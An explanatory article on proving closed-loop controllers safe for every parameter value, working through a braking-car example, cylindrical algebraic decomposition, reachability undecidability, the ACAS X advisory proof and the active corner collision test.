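# Verifying controllers for every parameter value, and how far the methods reach neural network policies

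## What it means to verify a controller for every parameter value

A controller is a rule that maps what a system senses to what it does. Examples include autopilots, thermostats and the emergency braking in a car. The physical system that a controller steers is called the plant, and engineers describe it with equations of motion. The controller and plant form a closed loop, in which the controller's output changes the plant's state and the new state becomes the controller's next input. A controller produced by training, such as a neural network, is usually called a policy.

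Almost every closed loop contains quantities whose exact values cannot be known in advance. Brakes wear, loads differ, and an engineer may retune a gain after delivery. A parameter is a quantity that the model leaves as a symbol or a range. In *Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems*, Krishnan and Deka (2026) describe the plant as a function f that takes the current state x and the control input u to the next state. The policy, with parameter θ, chooses u = π_θ(x), so the closed loop is F_θ(x) = f(x, π_θ(x)). Each value of θ produces a different closed loop, and a claim about one may not hold for another with a nearby value of θ. Their θ consists of feedback gains, which belong to the controller, but parameters can also belong to the plant, like the mass of a vehicle.

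To verify such a system for every parameter value is to prove one sentence with several "for all"s in it:

for every parameter value p in the set P, every initial state x₀ in the set X₀ and every time s ≥ 0, the state that the closed loop has reached at time s lies outside the unsafe set.

Sampled testing checks the same sentence at finitely many values of p and x₀. A single bad run refutes the sentence, but because p and x₀ usually range over infinitely many values, testing can't prove it without further knowledge of the system. A proof has to cover all the values at once, which is done by keeping p and x₀ as symbols and reasoning about the inequalities they satisfy.

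### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car is travelling along a straight road at speed v when its sensors detect an obstacle D metres ahead. The controller brakes fully as soon as the sensors detect an obstacle. The brakes take effect after a delay of t seconds and then slow the car at a constant b metres per second squared. The speed can be from 0 to 30 m/s, the braking from 5 to 10 m/s², and the delay up to half a second. The speed v is part of the initial state, while b and t are parameters, but verification must cover every value of all three, so their ranges can be treated as the sides of one parameter box.

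During the delay the car covers vt metres. It then needs v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b) metres. The car never rolls backwards, so its final position is also its furthest, and the "for every time" part of the safety sentence reduces to a condition on the stopping point:

for all v in [0, 30], b in [5, 10] and t in [0, 0.5]: vt + v²/(2b) ≤ D.

The left side increases with v and t and decreases with b, so its largest value is 15 + 90 = 105, at v = 30, t = 0.5 and b = 5. The whole sentence is true exactly when D ≥ 105 m.

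That last step is an example of quantifier elimination, which turns a formula with "for all" or "there exists" into an equivalent one without them. A computer can then compare D with 105 instead of having to try infinitely many speeds. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022) distinguishes the same two kinds of formula for vehicles following a planned path. Its "implicit" formulation states that the obstacle is outside the vehicle's body at every point of the path. Its "explicit" formulation is an equivalent test with no quantifier, which a vehicle could evaluate while moving.

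One can also eliminate only some of the variables. Removing v and t from the braking formula and keeping b leaves D ≥ 15 + 450/b, from which a designer can calculate how good the brakes must be for a given sensor range. Testing would produce a list of passes and failures, and the designer would have to guess the curve from them.

A method is sound if every case it accepts is safe, and complete if it accepts every safe case. The condition D ≥ 105 is both. The rule D ≥ 150 would be sound but incomplete, since it rejects 120 m, which is safe. The rule D ≥ 104 would be unsound. Unsoundness is the worse defect in a safety argument, so most methods that can't be both sound and complete give up completeness. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains everything the system can do and perhaps some things it can't. If this set avoids the unsafe states, the system is safe. Otherwise, the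 result is inconclusive.

### A million tests and a small corner

If the sensor range is D = 104.5 m, half a metre too short, the controller is unsafe, but only near one corner of the box. How likely is random testing to find a failure?

Near the corner, the stopping distance changes almost linearly. It falls by t + v/b = 6.5 m for each 1 m/s of speed removed, by v = 30 m for each second of delay removed, and by v²/(2b²) = 18 m for each 1 m/s² of braking added. The car fails when these reductions total less than the 0.5 m shortfall, so the failing region is approximately a small tetrahedron. Its three edges along the axes have lengths 0.5/6.5 ≈ 0.077, 0.5/30 ≈ 0.017 and 0.5/18 ≈ 0.028, and its volume is one sixth of their product, about 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. The box has volume 30 × 5 × 0.5 = 75, so the failing share is about 7.9 × 10⁻⁸, or 8 parts in 100 million.

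A single uniform sample lands in that region with probability 7.9 × 10⁻⁸. A million independent samples all miss the region and find no failure with probability (1 − 7.9 × 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.079) ≈ 0.92. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the tester would need around 38 million samples. Because there are three parameters, the failing volume falls with the cube of the shortfall. If the range were short by 5 cm instead of 50 cm, the unsafe share would be a thousand times smaller.

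Tests that find no failures still put a statistical bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent tests show no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without one, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/n, provided n is above 30. For the car, a million clean tests support a failure rate below 3 in a million. The unsafe corner is nearly forty times smaller than that bound, so it is consistent with the test results. The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled from. A fleet of old cars with worn brakes on a fast road would be in the unsafe corner far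 more often than uniform sampling suggests.

An experienced tester wouldn't sample uniformly in this example. Trying all eight corners of the box finds the failure immediately. So does a search that starts anywhere and keeps adjusting the parameters to lengthen the stopping distance, because every step that lengthens it leads towards the same corner. Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, so the case for proof shouldn't rest on outperforming it.

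The corner test is conclusive, though, because the stopping distance only ever rises with v and t and falls with b, which is a small theorem about all the values in the box. Without such a theorem, a controller can pass at every corner and still fail inside the box. For example, suppose b = 5 and t = 0.5, and the car is 60 m from a traffic light that will turn red in 2 seconds. The controller drives on if it can reach the line in time and otherwise brakes. At 0 m/s the car is safe, and at 30 m/s it reaches the line just in time. At 25 m/s it fails, because it covers only 50 m before the light changes and would need 12.5 + 62.5 = 75 m to stop. A directed search might well find this failure too, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no failure exists.

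In recent work, Krishnan and Deka train one model to predict how a plant will behave under a whole family of controllers, using learned coordinates in which the motion is approximately linear (a Koopman representation). To find the region of θ in which the model predicts well, they sample controllers and simulate each from a fixed set of starting states. They keep those for which the worst relative error over 12 steps is at most 15% (20% on one robot arm) and the true trajectory stays within its operating limits. The controllers that pass span a convex region. Krishnan and Deka draw new samples from this region and shrink it until at least 95% of a batch of 1,500 pass. They call the result the verified region, but note that untested parameters inside it may not meet the criterion. They also note that membership in the region shows that the model predicts well there, not that the controller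 stabilises the plant.

That standard seems reasonable for their purpose, which is to pick a good controller quickly, but it would be a poor one for safety. With a sensor range of 70 m, the braking car fails in roughly 3.5% of its parameter box, so a 95% rule with 1,500 samples would almost always accept it, even though the worst case needs a range of 105 m. "Verified" in a paper's title can mean either kind of result, so it is worth checking which.

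### Deciding real arithmetic by machine

We could check the braking formula by noting whether increasing each variable makes the inequality easier or harder to satisfy. That isn't enough for more complicated formulas, but a general method exists for an important class of them. In *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry* (reprinted in 1998), Tarski defined a decision method for a class of sentences as one that determines, in finitely many steps, whether any given sentence belongs to the class. He gave such a method for the class of true sentences built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Multiplying both sides of the braking formula by 2b, which is positive, puts it in this form: 2bvt + v² ≤ 2bD.

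Besides deciding whether a statement is true, Tarski's method can eliminate quantifiers, rewriting a formula as an equivalent one without them. For example, "there exists a real x with ax² + bx + c = 0, and a ≠ 0" is equivalent to "b² − 4ac ≥ 0 and a ≠ 0". (This example appears in *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (2025) with a strict inequality, which wrongly excludes double roots.) Tarski showed that every formula in this class has a quantifier-free equivalent, whatever the number of variables. The theorem covers only polynomials, not sines or exponentials, which is a difficulty for robot arms and some neural networks.

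Tarski found the method in 1930 and published it in 1948, but it was of no practical use for decades because no finite tower of exponentials bounds its running time. Collins changed this in 1975 with the algorithm in *Quantifier Elimination for Real Closed Fields by Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition*, which he wrote "offers renewed hope of practical applicability".

Cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) divides space into finitely many connected pieces, called cells, so that each polynomial in the formula is positive, negative, or zero throughout each cell. The formula therefore has the same truth value everywhere in a cell, and testing one sample point determines it. Checking one point per cell proves whether the formula holds at every point in the space.

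The braking problem is small enough to solve by hand if we fix t = 0.5 and D = 104.5. The car is then safe when v² + bv − 209b ≤ 0, and we need to eliminate "for all v in [0, 30]" to get a condition on b alone.

1. Projection. The algorithm looks for the values of b at which the picture above b changes. The two roots in v merge only where b² + 836b = 0, at b = 0 and b = −836, both outside the range. The curve crosses the edge v = 30 where 900 + 30b − 209b = 0, at b = 900/179 ≈ 5.028, and it crosses v = 0 only at b = 0. So the interval from 5 to 10 needs one cut, at 5.028.

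2. Lifting. Above each piece of the b-axis stands a column of cells, stacked in the v direction. (The columns are the "cylinders" of the name.) For b between 5 and 5.028, the curve runs just below v = 30 and cuts a thin sliver off the top of the column. For b between 5.028 and 10, the curve runs above 30, and nothing cuts the column between 0 and 30.

3. Evaluation. In the sliver, the sample point b = 5.01, v = 29.99 gives about +2.6, so the whole sliver is unsafe. In the large cell, b = 7, v = 15 gives −1,133, so the whole cell is safe. The boundaries are cells as well, and get sample points of their own.

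Checking the condition "for all v" now means checking every cell in the column, of which there are finitely many. The condition holds for all v exactly when b ≥ 900/179, the same threshold that the earlier formula D ≥ 15 + 450/b gives. Since the permitted braking starts at 5, the controller fails the full requirement. The failures lie in the strip 5 ≤ b < 900/179, which random tests would seldom enter.

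With more variables, the projection has to be repeated, removing one variable at a time until a single axis remains, and this repetition is why the method needs so much computation. Each projection has to consider pairs of polynomials to find where their roots coincide, so the number of polynomials roughly squares, and so do their degrees, roughly. Starting from 10 polynomials, squaring at each step gives 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10¹⁶. Squaring n times raises the starting number to the power 2ⁿ. *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition with Equational Constraints* (2019) gives a worst case in the order of (2dm) raised to the power 2^O(n) for m polynomials of degree at most d in n variables, where O(n) is at most proportional to n.

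Collins showed that when the number of variables n is fixed, his algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of polynomials, their degree and the length of their coefficients. Tarski's is exponential in the first two even with one variable. Better engineering won't remove the dependence on n, because for some inputs the output itself has to be that large. A user who needs only a verdict, and not a formula like D ≥ 15 + 450/b, can instead check the negation of the safety sentence, "there exist parameter values and an initial state that lead to a crash". This contains only "there exists" quantifiers, and algorithms for such sentences have much better worst-case running times in theory.

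Doubly exponential growth in running time becomes a problem with only a few variables. *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition with Equational Constraints* describes a "doubly exponential wall", beyond which adding a variable makes progress infeasible. Kheterpal and colleagues found that quantifier elimination doesn't finish in a reasonable time for paths with more than a few symbolic parameters. Each parameter that a proof leaves symbolic is another variable, so proofs that cover more parameters take much longer to compute. Some later methods avoid this growth by exploiting geometry, and others by computing approximate answers for one small box of values at a time.

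### Reachability, and why there is no general algorithm

The braking example used algebra only after the equations of motion had been solved, which was easy because the car's deceleration was constant. Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026), in *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, give two reasons why symbolic elimination has had limited use in control. The first is its complexity, and the second is that algebraic methods cannot in general solve reachability, the question of which states a system can enter over time.

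The difficulty already appears in simple models of systems that mix continuous motion with switching. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) study hybrid automata, which have a finite number of modes and real-valued variables that change continuously within each mode. The braking car is one, with a waiting mode and a braking mode. Their example is a water tank whose level falls at between 2 and 4 cm per second with the valve in one position and rises at between 1 and 3 cm per second with it in the other. An automaton is "rectangular" when its rates stay within fixed intervals like these.

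An algorithm can always decide whether an unsafe state is reachable if the automaton never compares two variables with different rates and a variable gets a fresh value whenever its rate changes. If either condition is dropped, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every automaton in the class. Reachability is decidable for automata whose variables are ordinary clocks, but Henzinger and colleagues showed that adding even a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes it undecidable. The resulting machine can simulate a computer with two counters, so an algorithm for its reachability would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Mitra concludes in the course slides *Reachability analysis* that fully automatic safety verification is impossible for rectangular hybrid automata as a class.

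Parameters make verification harder. *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999) shows that for automata with only clocks, finding which parameter values work is undecidable even with one parameter.

Proofs about particular controllers are still possible, because undecidability rules out only a single procedure that works for all of them. In a given case, a person or a program can often find a quantity from which safety follows. For the car, let x be the distance covered so far and w the current speed. While the brakes are on, x grows at rate w and w falls at rate b, so x + w²/(2b) doesn't change. At the start of braking it equals vt + v²/(2b). If that is at most D, then x can never exceed D. This argument doesn't require solving for the motion, and checking it is again a problem in real arithmetic, which Tarski's procedure can decide. Finding such an argument may take ingenuity, and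 a search for one may never end. The alternative is to compute an over-approximation of the reachable states and accept that the answer will sometimes be "don't know".

### The proof is about the model

Every proof of this kind assumes that its equations describe the system. The condition D ≥ 105 m protects a car whose brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² and respond within half a second. On ice that allows only 3 m/s², the same car needs 15 + 150 = 165 m. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply there. The derivation also treated the car as a point. If x marks the car's centre and the bumper is 2 m further forward, the requirement is 107 m. Kheterpal and colleagues note that many papers on trajectory planning and collision avoidance model the vehicle as a point, although contact with any part of a real vehicle is a collision.

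Tests on the physical vehicle include the ice, the bumper and whatever else the modeller forgot, but only at the values that somebody tried. Simulator tests share the model's omissions and still sample only finitely many points. Widening the range in the model, say to include braking as weak as 3 m/s², brings some of the forgotten cases under the theorem, but here it requires 60 m of extra sensor range. Only measurement can show whether the real brakes stay within the modelled braking range.

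## The ACAS X aircraft proof: what symbolic parameters showed about a tested system

When two aircraft are about to come too close, and neither the pilots nor air traffic control has prevented it, an onboard collision avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop the first such system, TCAS, after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s. TCAS has prevented many collisions, though in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

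ACAS X is the FAA's next-generation airborne collision avoidance system. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved at which positions and speeds each ACAS X advisory is safe, then compared the result with the advisories the system gives. Other researchers had already tested ACAS X on large numbers of simulated encounters, so the comparison gives some idea of what a symbolic proof adds to testing.

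### A table of scores

The core of ACAS X is a lookup table that holds a score for every piece of advice the system could give in each of many sample situations. The designers computed these scores from a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. A near-collision carries a large penalty, and issuing advice carries a small one because pilots won't accept a system that keeps interrupting them. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the sample situations and, with some extra rules, picks the advice with the best score.

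The advice, called an advisory, is always about vertical speed. The 16 ordinary advisories range from "Do Not Climb" to an instruction to climb at 2,500 ft/min or more. The system can also display "Clear of Conflict", which asks for no action, and has a special advisory for several intruders at once. ACAS Xu, a related system for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns, and researchers have trained neural networks to imitate its tables. The proof by Jeannin and colleagues concerns the table for large crewed aircraft and does not involve a neural network.

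The table splits a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 interpolation regions, far too many for a direct proof about the closed loop. Jeannin and colleagues therefore first looked for a safe region for each advisory without using the table. A safe region is a set of situations in which following that advisory can't lead to a near-collision. They then looked up what the table advises in each situation.

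### From a flight path to a safe region

The FAA defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. These distances define a flat cylinder around each aircraft, which engineers call a puck. Seen from the side, the puck is a rectangle 1,000 ft wide and 200 ft high.

The intruder is at horizontal distance r from the pilot's own aircraft and height h above it. The two aircraft close at a constant horizontal speed c, and the pilot's aircraft has vertical speed v. Suppose that ACAS X advises a climb rate of at least u, where u > v, and that the pilot responds with an upward acceleration of at least a. The puck has radius R and half-height H. All of these quantities stay symbolic in the proof. For simplicity, suppose also that the intruder flies level. If it climbs or descends steadily, v and u can be measured relative to it.

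A pilot who does the least that the advisory allows accelerates at a until the climb rate reaches u, and then holds that rate. After t seconds the aircraft has moved ct towards the intruder, and its height has changed by

y(t) = vt + at²/2 while t < (u − v)/a,

y(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a) from then on.

The path is a parabola followed by a straight line. A pilot who accelerates harder or climbs faster stays above it, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is always either beside the puck or underneath it:

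for every t ≥ 0: |r − ct| > R or h < y(t) − H.

This is the "implicit" form of the safe region, with a quantifier over time. To remove the quantifier, Jeannin and colleagues traced the lower edge of the area that the rectangle sweeps out. While the aircraft is still descending, the rear bottom corner draws that edge. At the lowest point the whole bottom side does, and once the aircraft is climbing, the front bottom corner takes over. Each corner follows a shifted copy of the flight path, so every piece of the edge has a polynomial formula. For an intruder far enough away to meet the straight part of the path, the condition is

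h < (u/c)(r − R) − (u − v)²/(2a) − H.

For example, an aircraft is flying level, and an intruder 4,000 ft ahead is closing at 200 ft/s. ACAS X advises a climb of 1,500 ft/min, which is 25 ft/s, and the pilot accelerates at a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s². The right side is 437.5 − 39 − 100, or about 299 ft. The advisory is safe if the intruder is less than 299 ft above the aircraft, because the aircraft will climb over it in time.

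Real pilots don't react at once, so the FAA's design allows them up to five seconds to respond to a first advisory. The fuller model lets the pilot accelerate in either direction during that delay, up to a limit. If the pilot in the example spends the five seconds accelerating downwards at half of gravity, the same climb advisory is then safe only if the intruder is more than 678 ft below. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such a pilot may be unrealistic, but a worst-case proof has to cover everything its assumptions permit.

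Most encounters aren't head-on. If both aircraft fly straight and the intruder would pass n feet to one side, it crosses a narrower slice of the puck, with half-width √(R² − n²). The encounter can then be treated as head-on with that smaller radius. If n is greater than R, the aircraft miss each other whatever their heights. This reduction removes a variable, which helps considerably with quantifier elimination. It works only for straight flight at a constant relative velocity.

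### A logic for programs that move

The argument so far assumes that the pilot follows a single advisory forever. In a real encounter, ACAS X may change its advice several times, and the pilot may continually vary the acceleration. To cover all these possibilities, Jeannin and colleagues wrote the encounter as a program in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

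Programs in this logic can contain ordinary assignments, but also steps that no ordinary computer could run. One kind of step gives a variable any real value at all. Another lets the variables follow a differential equation for any length of time, as long as a stated condition holds. A test step discards every run in which its condition is false. The simplest ACAS X program repeats three steps any number of times:

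1. The system keeps its current advisory, or switches to any other whose safe region contains the present situation.
2. The pilot picks any acceleration.
3. The aircraft move according to their equations of motion, for as long as the pilot either meets the advised climb rate or accelerates towards it at a or more.

The safety claim has the form p → [α]q, which means that if p is true at the start, q is true after every run of the program α. Here p is the condition that the intruder is in the safe region of the first advisory, and q is the condition that it is outside the puck. The motion in step 3 may stop at any moment, so the claim covers every moment of the encounter.

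KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. It breaks a claim about a program into smaller claims, and eventually into statements of real arithmetic, which it can pass to quantifier elimination software. Jeannin and colleagues used it to prove that the program is safe with the implicit region, and that the implicit and explicit regions are equivalent. They had first tried to prove safety directly with the explicit region, but found that much harder.

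The arithmetic had 18 variables, and most of the work went into simplifying it by hand until the software could handle it. Kheterpal and colleagues later estimated the human effort at "on the order of hundreds of hours". They then automated the step from the implicit to the explicit region with a geometric method. They also found that standard quantifier elimination took only 1.1 seconds for one symbolic ACAS X path from which time had already been eliminated, although Jeannin and colleagues had written that it couldn't produce the explicit region in a reasonable time. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since the full problem has more variables and cases than a single path, but how a person poses the problem evidently makes a large difference.

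### What the table advised

The conference paper *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) reported an early comparison, using version 12 of the table and only head-on encounters. The journal paper used version 13 and covered all of the roughly 648 billion situations stored in the table. The checks took about eight days on a cluster of ten 48-core machines. Jeannin and colleagues repeated them for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration limits, so some entries below are ranges.

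| Check | Situations checked | Advice fails, but another advisory passes | No advisory passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12: first advisory, head-on | 4,461,600 | 32,782 | 11,524 |
| Version 13: first advisory | about 196 billion | 14.8–15.5 billion | 10.4–13.5 billion |
| Version 13: allowing one later correction | about 648 billion | 32–899 million | 11.0–14.2 billion |

In the head-on comparison, about 1% of situations failed in one of the two ways (the paper reports 1.2%). In the larger check of first advisories, the system gave advice that was wrong by the proof's standard in about 8% of situations, even though a better advisory was available. Jeannin and colleagues call these cases counterexamples.

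One of them begins with the pilot's aircraft climbing at 1,980 ft/min, or 33 ft/s. The intruder is 4,000 ft ahead and 600 ft higher, descending at 25 ft/s. The two close horizontally at 200 ft/s, so they will be at the same horizontal position in 20 seconds. If both keep their current velocities, they pass through the same altitude after about 10 seconds, still about 1,900 ft apart. When they come within 500 ft horizontally, at 17.5 seconds, the pilot's aircraft is already 415 ft above the intruder.

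The table's advice in this situation is "Do Not Climb". Suppose the pilot obeys at once and levels off with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. The aircraft gains another 68 ft in the roughly four seconds this takes. The intruder is 95 ft above the aircraft at 17.5 seconds, inside the 100 ft limit, and only 32 ft above at 20 seconds. Following the advisory causes a near-collision in a crossing that would otherwise have been safe. Advice to maintain the climb would have been safe.

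### Which disagreements were hazards

Most of the 15 billion first-advisory counterexamples probably weren't hazards. When Jeannin and colleagues showed early results to the ACAS X designers, the designers replied that the standard was too strict. The proof had required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X is designed to begin with mild advice or none and strengthen it if the aircraft keep converging. In the "Do Not Climb" encounter, the near-collision happens only if ACAS X neither strengthens nor reverses its advice in the next 17 seconds and both aircraft otherwise hold their vertical speeds. A fast-climbing aircraft may be more likely to level off. The ACAS X team still regarded the system's behaviour in this encounter as a fault, which they had found independently in simulation and were correcting in a later version.

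The objection led to a second standard. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe, or if later advice can still make it safe. To test for this, Jeannin and colleagues follow the first advisory for a few seconds and find the lowest and highest positions the aircraft could have reached. For a climb advisory, they then apply the strongest climb advisory from the lowest position and the strongest descend advisory from the highest. If either plan is certain to clear the intruder, the first advisory passes. Under this standard, the counterexamples fell to between 0.005% and 0.14% of all situations.

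These remaining cases are more worrying. In one, both aircraft are descending, the pilot's at 2,000 ft/min and the intruder, 300 ft higher, at 3,000 ft/min. They are 1,500 ft apart horizontally and closing at only 90 ft/s, so they will spend about seven seconds within horizontal range of each other. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. If the pilot starts to comply after five seconds and can follow a second advisory only after seven, no correction works. The strongest descent that ACAS X can advise is 2,500 ft/min, which is too slow to stay below the intruder, and by then it is too late to climb past it. An initial advisory of "Do Not Descend" or "Climb" would have been safeable, because further climb advisories could still have kept the aircraft apart.

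A counterexample to the safeable test isn't always a hazard, because the test's conditions are sound but not complete. The test fixes one follow-up advisory in advance, while ACAS X selects it later, once the direction the pilot has taken is known.

The counts are also a poor measure of how dangerous the system is, because a situation is a counterexample only if a better advisory exists, and fewer situations have one when pilots react slowly. With almost no stray acceleration by the pilot, lengthening the reaction times from the shortest setting to the longest cut the safeable counterexamples from 266 million to 32 million, but the number of situations with no acceptable advisory rose from 11.0 to 11.6 billion.

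### Aircraft that turn and robots that stop

The strongest assumption in the ACAS X proof is that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed it by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. They proved that from suitable regions the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does within a known limit on its acceleration. Some limit is necessary because no manoeuvre can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile intruder. However, their result guarantees only that a safe response exists, whereas the earlier theorem covers every way of complying with an advisory.

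Turning is harder because the solutions to its equations of motion contain sines and cosines, which take the problem outside the arithmetic that Tarski's method can decide. In *Formal Verification of Curved Flight Collision Avoidance Maneuvers* (2009), Platzer and Clarke avoided solving the equations. They studied a manoeuvre in which two aircraft agree on a centre and circle it with the same angular velocity ω. Let x and y be their positions. While they circle, the difference between their velocities is ω times the vector x − y turned through 90 degrees. This difference is always perpendicular to the line between the aircraft, so the distance between them never changes. For every value of p, if they enter the circle at least p apart, they stay at least p apart for as long as they circle. The argument needs only polynomials. Most of the remaining work concerned how the aircraft enter and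 leave the circle, since they can't change direction instantly. The proof assumes that both aircraft agree on the manoeuvre and begin it together.

*Envelopes and Waves* (Kouskoulas, Machado and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for agreement. Each vehicle turns along an arc and then flies straight, and its turn radius, final bearing and changing speed are known only to lie within given ranges. The method either shows that the vehicles can't collide or over-approximates where and when they might. Vertical advisories could then keep two aircraft at different heights during that time. The supporting library for the Coq proof assistant is about 40,000 lines long.

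A ground robot, unlike an aircraft, can stop. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, by Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), uses the same logic as the ACAS X proof, again with symbolic limits on speed, braking and reaction time. No proof can guarantee that a robot will never be hit, so the paper proves "passive safety", which means that if a moving obstacle hits the robot, the robot has already stopped. A robot could meet that standard by stopping in front of a vehicle that has no room to brake, so the paper also proves a stricter one, "passive friendly safety", which leaves the other vehicle enough room to stop. Unlike the ACAS X proof, this one also allows for bounded errors in the sensors and actuators.

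### Proof and simulation on the same system

The theorems about the ACAS X regions cover a continuous range of situations and every value of the symbolic parameters, but the comparison with the table checked only the situations that the table stores. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between them, and Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test that guarantees nothing about the values in between. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and left out the rules that ACAS X applies on top of the table. So nobody had proved that ACAS X as a whole was safe, and the many counterexamples showed that the table didn't meet the proof's conditions everywhere.

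Simulation had also found the "Do Not Climb" fault. The proof was useful mainly because its standard of safety didn't come from the designers' model. That model, the Markov decision process behind the table, divides time and space into steps, and any analysis of it inherits the resulting errors. The proof's safe regions come from continuous equations of motion, and because their parameters are symbols, they can be applied to a new version of the table without a new proof. They also show whether a better advisory was available for each failure, which a simulated collision alone doesn't show.

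Simulation, however, can estimate how often a problem would arise. The first advisory failed in 8% of the table's entries, but the designers had spaced those entries unevenly to suit the system's performance, so the figure could correspond to a large or a tiny share of real encounters. Simulations of ACAS X have used tracks from recorded flights and far more detailed encounter models, so their failure rates have some connection with actual traffic.

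Jeannin and colleagues used the proof to choose simulations. They turned many of the first-advisory counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, and the system resolved many of these by issuing later advisories. They then built another set of short encounters from the safeable counterexamples and gave it to the ACAS X designers for stress testing.

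## The active corner method: exact safe regions for smooth paths

In the ACAS X proof, Jeannin and colleagues worked out by hand which corners and side of the puck form the lower edge of the area it sweeps. Kheterpal and colleagues found that the same pattern holds for any convex polygon that moves through the plane without rotating. Every part of the swept area's boundary is either the path of a corner or a side of the polygon at one of a few points along its path. Their active corner method uses this to turn a path and a polygon into an exact, quantifier-free collision test.

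The method takes the vehicle's shape and a formula y = f(x) for the path of its centre, and returns a condition on the coordinates (X, Y) of a point obstacle.

### Following two corners

The active corners are the vehicle's furthest left and furthest right corners, as seen from behind when facing its direction of travel. As the vehicle moves, these two corners trace the edges of the band it sweeps. For an upright rectangle, they are the top-left and bottom-right corners when it moves up and to the right, and the top-right and bottom-left corners when it moves down and to the right. If the polygon is symmetric about its centre, the active corners are always opposite each other.

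The active pair changes only at transition points, where the path runs parallel to one of the polygon's edges, because both ends of that edge are then equally far out, measured perpendicular to the path. A regular hexagon with a horizontal side has edges at 0°, 60° and 120°, so one pair of corners is active while the path's angle is between 0° and 60°, another between 60° and 120°, and the third between 120° and 180°.

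Because the polygon doesn't rotate, every corner keeps a fixed offset from the centre. A corner that is u to the right of the centre and v above it follows the curve y = f(x − u) + v, which is the centre's path shifted by the same amounts. The quantity Y − f(X − u) − v is therefore positive if the obstacle is above that corner's path and negative if it is below. An obstacle between the paths of the two active corners gives one positive and one negative value, and an obstacle exactly on a path gives zero. Both cases satisfy the product test:

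(Y − f(X − u₁) − v₁) · (Y − f(X − u₂) − v₂) ≤ 0.

The product test needs only the obstacle's position and two values of f, but it misses part of the swept area near a transition point. When a rectangle descends, levels off and then climbs, its whole bottom side lies on the boundary at the lowest point, while the corner paths cross above the middle of that side. Kheterpal and colleagues call the missed area the "notch". To include it, they place a copy of the polygon at each transition point and check whether the obstacle is inside that copy.

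### A rectangle on a parabola

The later paper *Automatic Certification of the Active Corner Method for Collision Avoidance* (Kheterpal, Slagel and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 units high whose centre follows y = x². The slope of the path is 2x, which is zero only at x = 0, so the path is parallel to the horizontal sides only there. The path is never vertical, so the vertical sides produce no transition points.

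On the right half of the parabola, where the path climbs, the top-left corner follows y = (x + 2)² + 1 and the bottom-right corner follows y = (x − 2)² − 1. On the left half, the top-right corner follows y = (x − 2)² + 1 and the bottom-left corner follows y = (x + 2)² − 1. The overview in the 2026 paper combines these into a test with three parts. An obstacle is unsafe if at least one of them holds:

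1. (Y − (X + 2)² − 1) · (Y − (X − 2)² + 1) ≤ 0
2. (Y − (X − 2)² − 1) · (Y − (X + 2)² + 1) ≤ 0
3. −2 ≤ X ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ Y ≤ 1

The table applies the test to four obstacles.

| Obstacle | Product 1 | Product 2 | Inside the rectangle at x = 0? | Result of the test | Does the vehicle hit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 135 | 215 | no | safe | no |
| (3, 5) | −105 | −57 | no | unsafe | yes |
| (0, −0.5) | 19.25 | 19.25 | yes | unsafe | yes |
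| (0, 2) | 3 | 3 | no | safe | yes |

The first obstacle is below the region the rectangle sweeps, since the bottom-right corner passes 3 units above it. The second is between the corner paths. The centre passes 4 units above it, but the rectangle covers it when the centre is at (2.2, 4.84). The third is in the notch, below all four corner paths, and only the check at the transition point detects it.

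The fourth result is wrong. The obstacle at (0, 2) is below the corner paths, which cross the line X = 0 at heights 3 and 5, and above the top of the rectangle at the transition point, which is at height 1. But the rectangle covers the obstacle when the rectangle's centre reaches (1.4, 1.96). The three-part formula misses a small unsafe region just above the notch that contains this obstacle, so the formula is unsound as printed.

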